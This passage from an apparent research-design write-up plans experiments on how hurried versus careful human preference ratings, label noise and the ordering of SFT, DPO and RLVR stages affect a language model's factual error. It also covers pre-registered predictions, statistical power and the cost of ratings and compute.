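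Reversing labels at random would be much cheaper than hiring hurried raters, but it wouldn't test the effect of consistent mistakes. If a rater is right 90% of the time and the researchers reverse 30% of the labels at random, the right answer still wins 66% of comparisons. Randomly reversing fewer than half the labels weakens a correct preference but never turns it into a wrong one. This helps explain why *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found reward models fairly robust to 30% reversed labels. Hurried raters, in contrast, may consistently prefer a wrong answer because it is longer or sounds more confident.

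Systematic errors can also affect training differently from random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared randomly reversed labels with labels reversed according to the answers' length. At length-based error rates of 20% or more, a method designed to withstand noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. Researchers who can't afford human raters should at least imitate the errors hurried people make.

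The mixed runs can't detect harm that spreads evenly to every domain. Detecting it requires two more kinds of run, one with careful ratings in every domain and one with hurried ratings in every domain. If error is 6 points higher with hurried ratings everywhere than with careful ratings everywhere, but the two conditions differ by only 4 points in the mixed runs, about 2 points probably come from spillover.

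Researchers can also use the result to estimate how much of an observed D is due to poor rating. Suppose hurried raters err 25 percentage points more often than careful ones and the model's error rises by 5 points, or 0.2 points for each point of rater error. If the raters in the developer's own pipeline err 15 points more often in the weakly rated domains, poor rating should contribute about 3 points to D. An observed D of 8 points would leave 5 for other causes. This calculation assumes that the model's error rises linearly with rater error, which the researchers could check by adding a third condition with a moderate time limit.

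### Leaving out and reordering training stages

Changing the ratings shows their effect within one training recipe, but that effect may depend on the stages before and after preference training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a design for testing this. They trained three base models on survey answers that matched the majority opinion of one of two demographic groups, mixed in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%. They used five sequences of training stages: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then reinforcement learning, and SFT then both in either order.

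When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance in the data least if reinforcement learning was the last training stage, and more if DPO was. A second round of SFT on balanced data could remove an existing leaning, but DPO on balanced data left most of it in place. These results concern opinions and may not carry over to factual errors, but they show that a rating effect measured after DPO could change by the end of the pipeline.

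A similar set of runs for the rating experiment could look like this. Every sequence starts with SFT, as in Liu and colleagues' study.

| Training stages | Ratings | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 2 |
| SFT, then warmth training | None | 2 |
| SFT, then RLVR | None | 2 |
| SFT, then DPO | Careful in half the domains, hurried in the other half | 8 |
| SFT, then DPO | Careful everywhere | 2 |
| SFT, then DPO | Hurried everywhere | 2 |
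| SFT, DPO, then RLVR | Half careful, half hurried | 4 |
| SFT, RLVR, then DPO | Half careful, half hurried | 4 |

The six runs without ratings are controls. If they show a gap between the domains that are usually weakly rated and the rest, the preference raters in this experiment can't have caused it. The last two rows show whether RLVR removes the effect of hurried ratings, leaves it unchanged or increases it.

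### Predictions to record in advance

The researchers should publish their predictions before training begins, including the smallest effect they would consider important. The table uses 2 percentage points as an example. "Usual D" means the difference between domains with poor ordinary raters and domains with good ones.

| Comparison | If poor rating explains the usual D | If other differences between domains explain it |
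|---|---|---|
| Hurried minus careful ratings in the same domain | Error at least 2 points higher | Less than 2 points either way |
| Usual D with careful ratings everywhere | Close to zero | About as large as in the developer's model |
| Usual D after SFT and RLVR only | Close to zero | Positive |
| Domains where hurried raters did worst | Largest increase in error | No clear pattern |

The first prediction is about the difference in error between hurried and careful ratings. It doesn't require error to rise after training, since even hurried ratings may improve the model. Both explanations may also be partly true. For example, hurried ratings could add 3 points of error while most of the usual D remains under careful ratings.

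To show that rating has no important effect, the whole confidence interval has to fall between −2 and +2 points. A small estimate isn't enough, because an estimate of 1 point with a margin of 3 would be compatible with both no effect and an effect of 4 points, twice the chosen threshold.

### Statistical power and cost

Earlier studies give only a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reversing 40% of the labels lowered a DPO model's agreement with held-out human preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that performance on summaries and dialogue can be highly sensitive to the error rate in the preference data. Neither study measured factual accuracy, which could be affected less.

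The next table gives estimates of the smallest effect that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting. The estimates assume 300 test questions per domain, with 15% of answers changing between right and wrong from one condition to the other. They also assume that random differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points per domain, and that the true effect varies between domains with a standard deviation of 3 points.

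| Domains | Mixed runs | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 8 | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 40 | 2 | 0.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 40 | 8 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

Doubling the number of domains helps more than quadrupling the number of runs. Repeated runs are still necessary because results in related subjects may shift together. If one run happens to do badly in all areas of history, ten history domains don't provide ten independent results. Each pair of mixed runs should use a new random assignment, and a pilot should train the same model several times on identical data to measure how much results vary by chance.

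The effect also depends on the amount of preference data. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 10,000 of the pairs in which the larger model's response was always preferred, it gave up right answers 14.3% of the time, only 1.8 points more than after SFT. With 75,000 pairs, the rate was 31.1%. An experiment with a few thousand pairs could therefore miss an effect that would be large in the full recipe.

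Human ratings would probably be the main expense. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute reading judgment. At that price, one hurried rating for each of 75,000 pairs would cost $112,500 to $225,000, and specialists with more time would cost much more. For questions with reliable answer keys, the researchers could use the key instead of careful raters, but the experiment would then compare hurried people with perfect rating, which no human rater could achieve.

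They could also collect 5,000 hurried ratings for $7,500 to $15,000 and train a model to predict how hurried people would label the remaining pairs. The labels should be drawn according to the model's probabilities, so that if it predicts that 60% of people would prefer a wrong answer, that answer wins about 60% of the time rather than always. The researchers would also need a separate set of human ratings to check that the model makes the same mistakes as people in every domain.

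Computing would cost less. Each repaired reading run by Chandna and colleagues took eight A100 graphics processors about three days, or 576 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 26 such runs would cost about $30,000. DPO on short questions should need less computing than reinforcement learning on long stories, although three-stage sequences would need more. With a fixed budget, the researchers should therefore pay for ratings from more domains before adding training runs.
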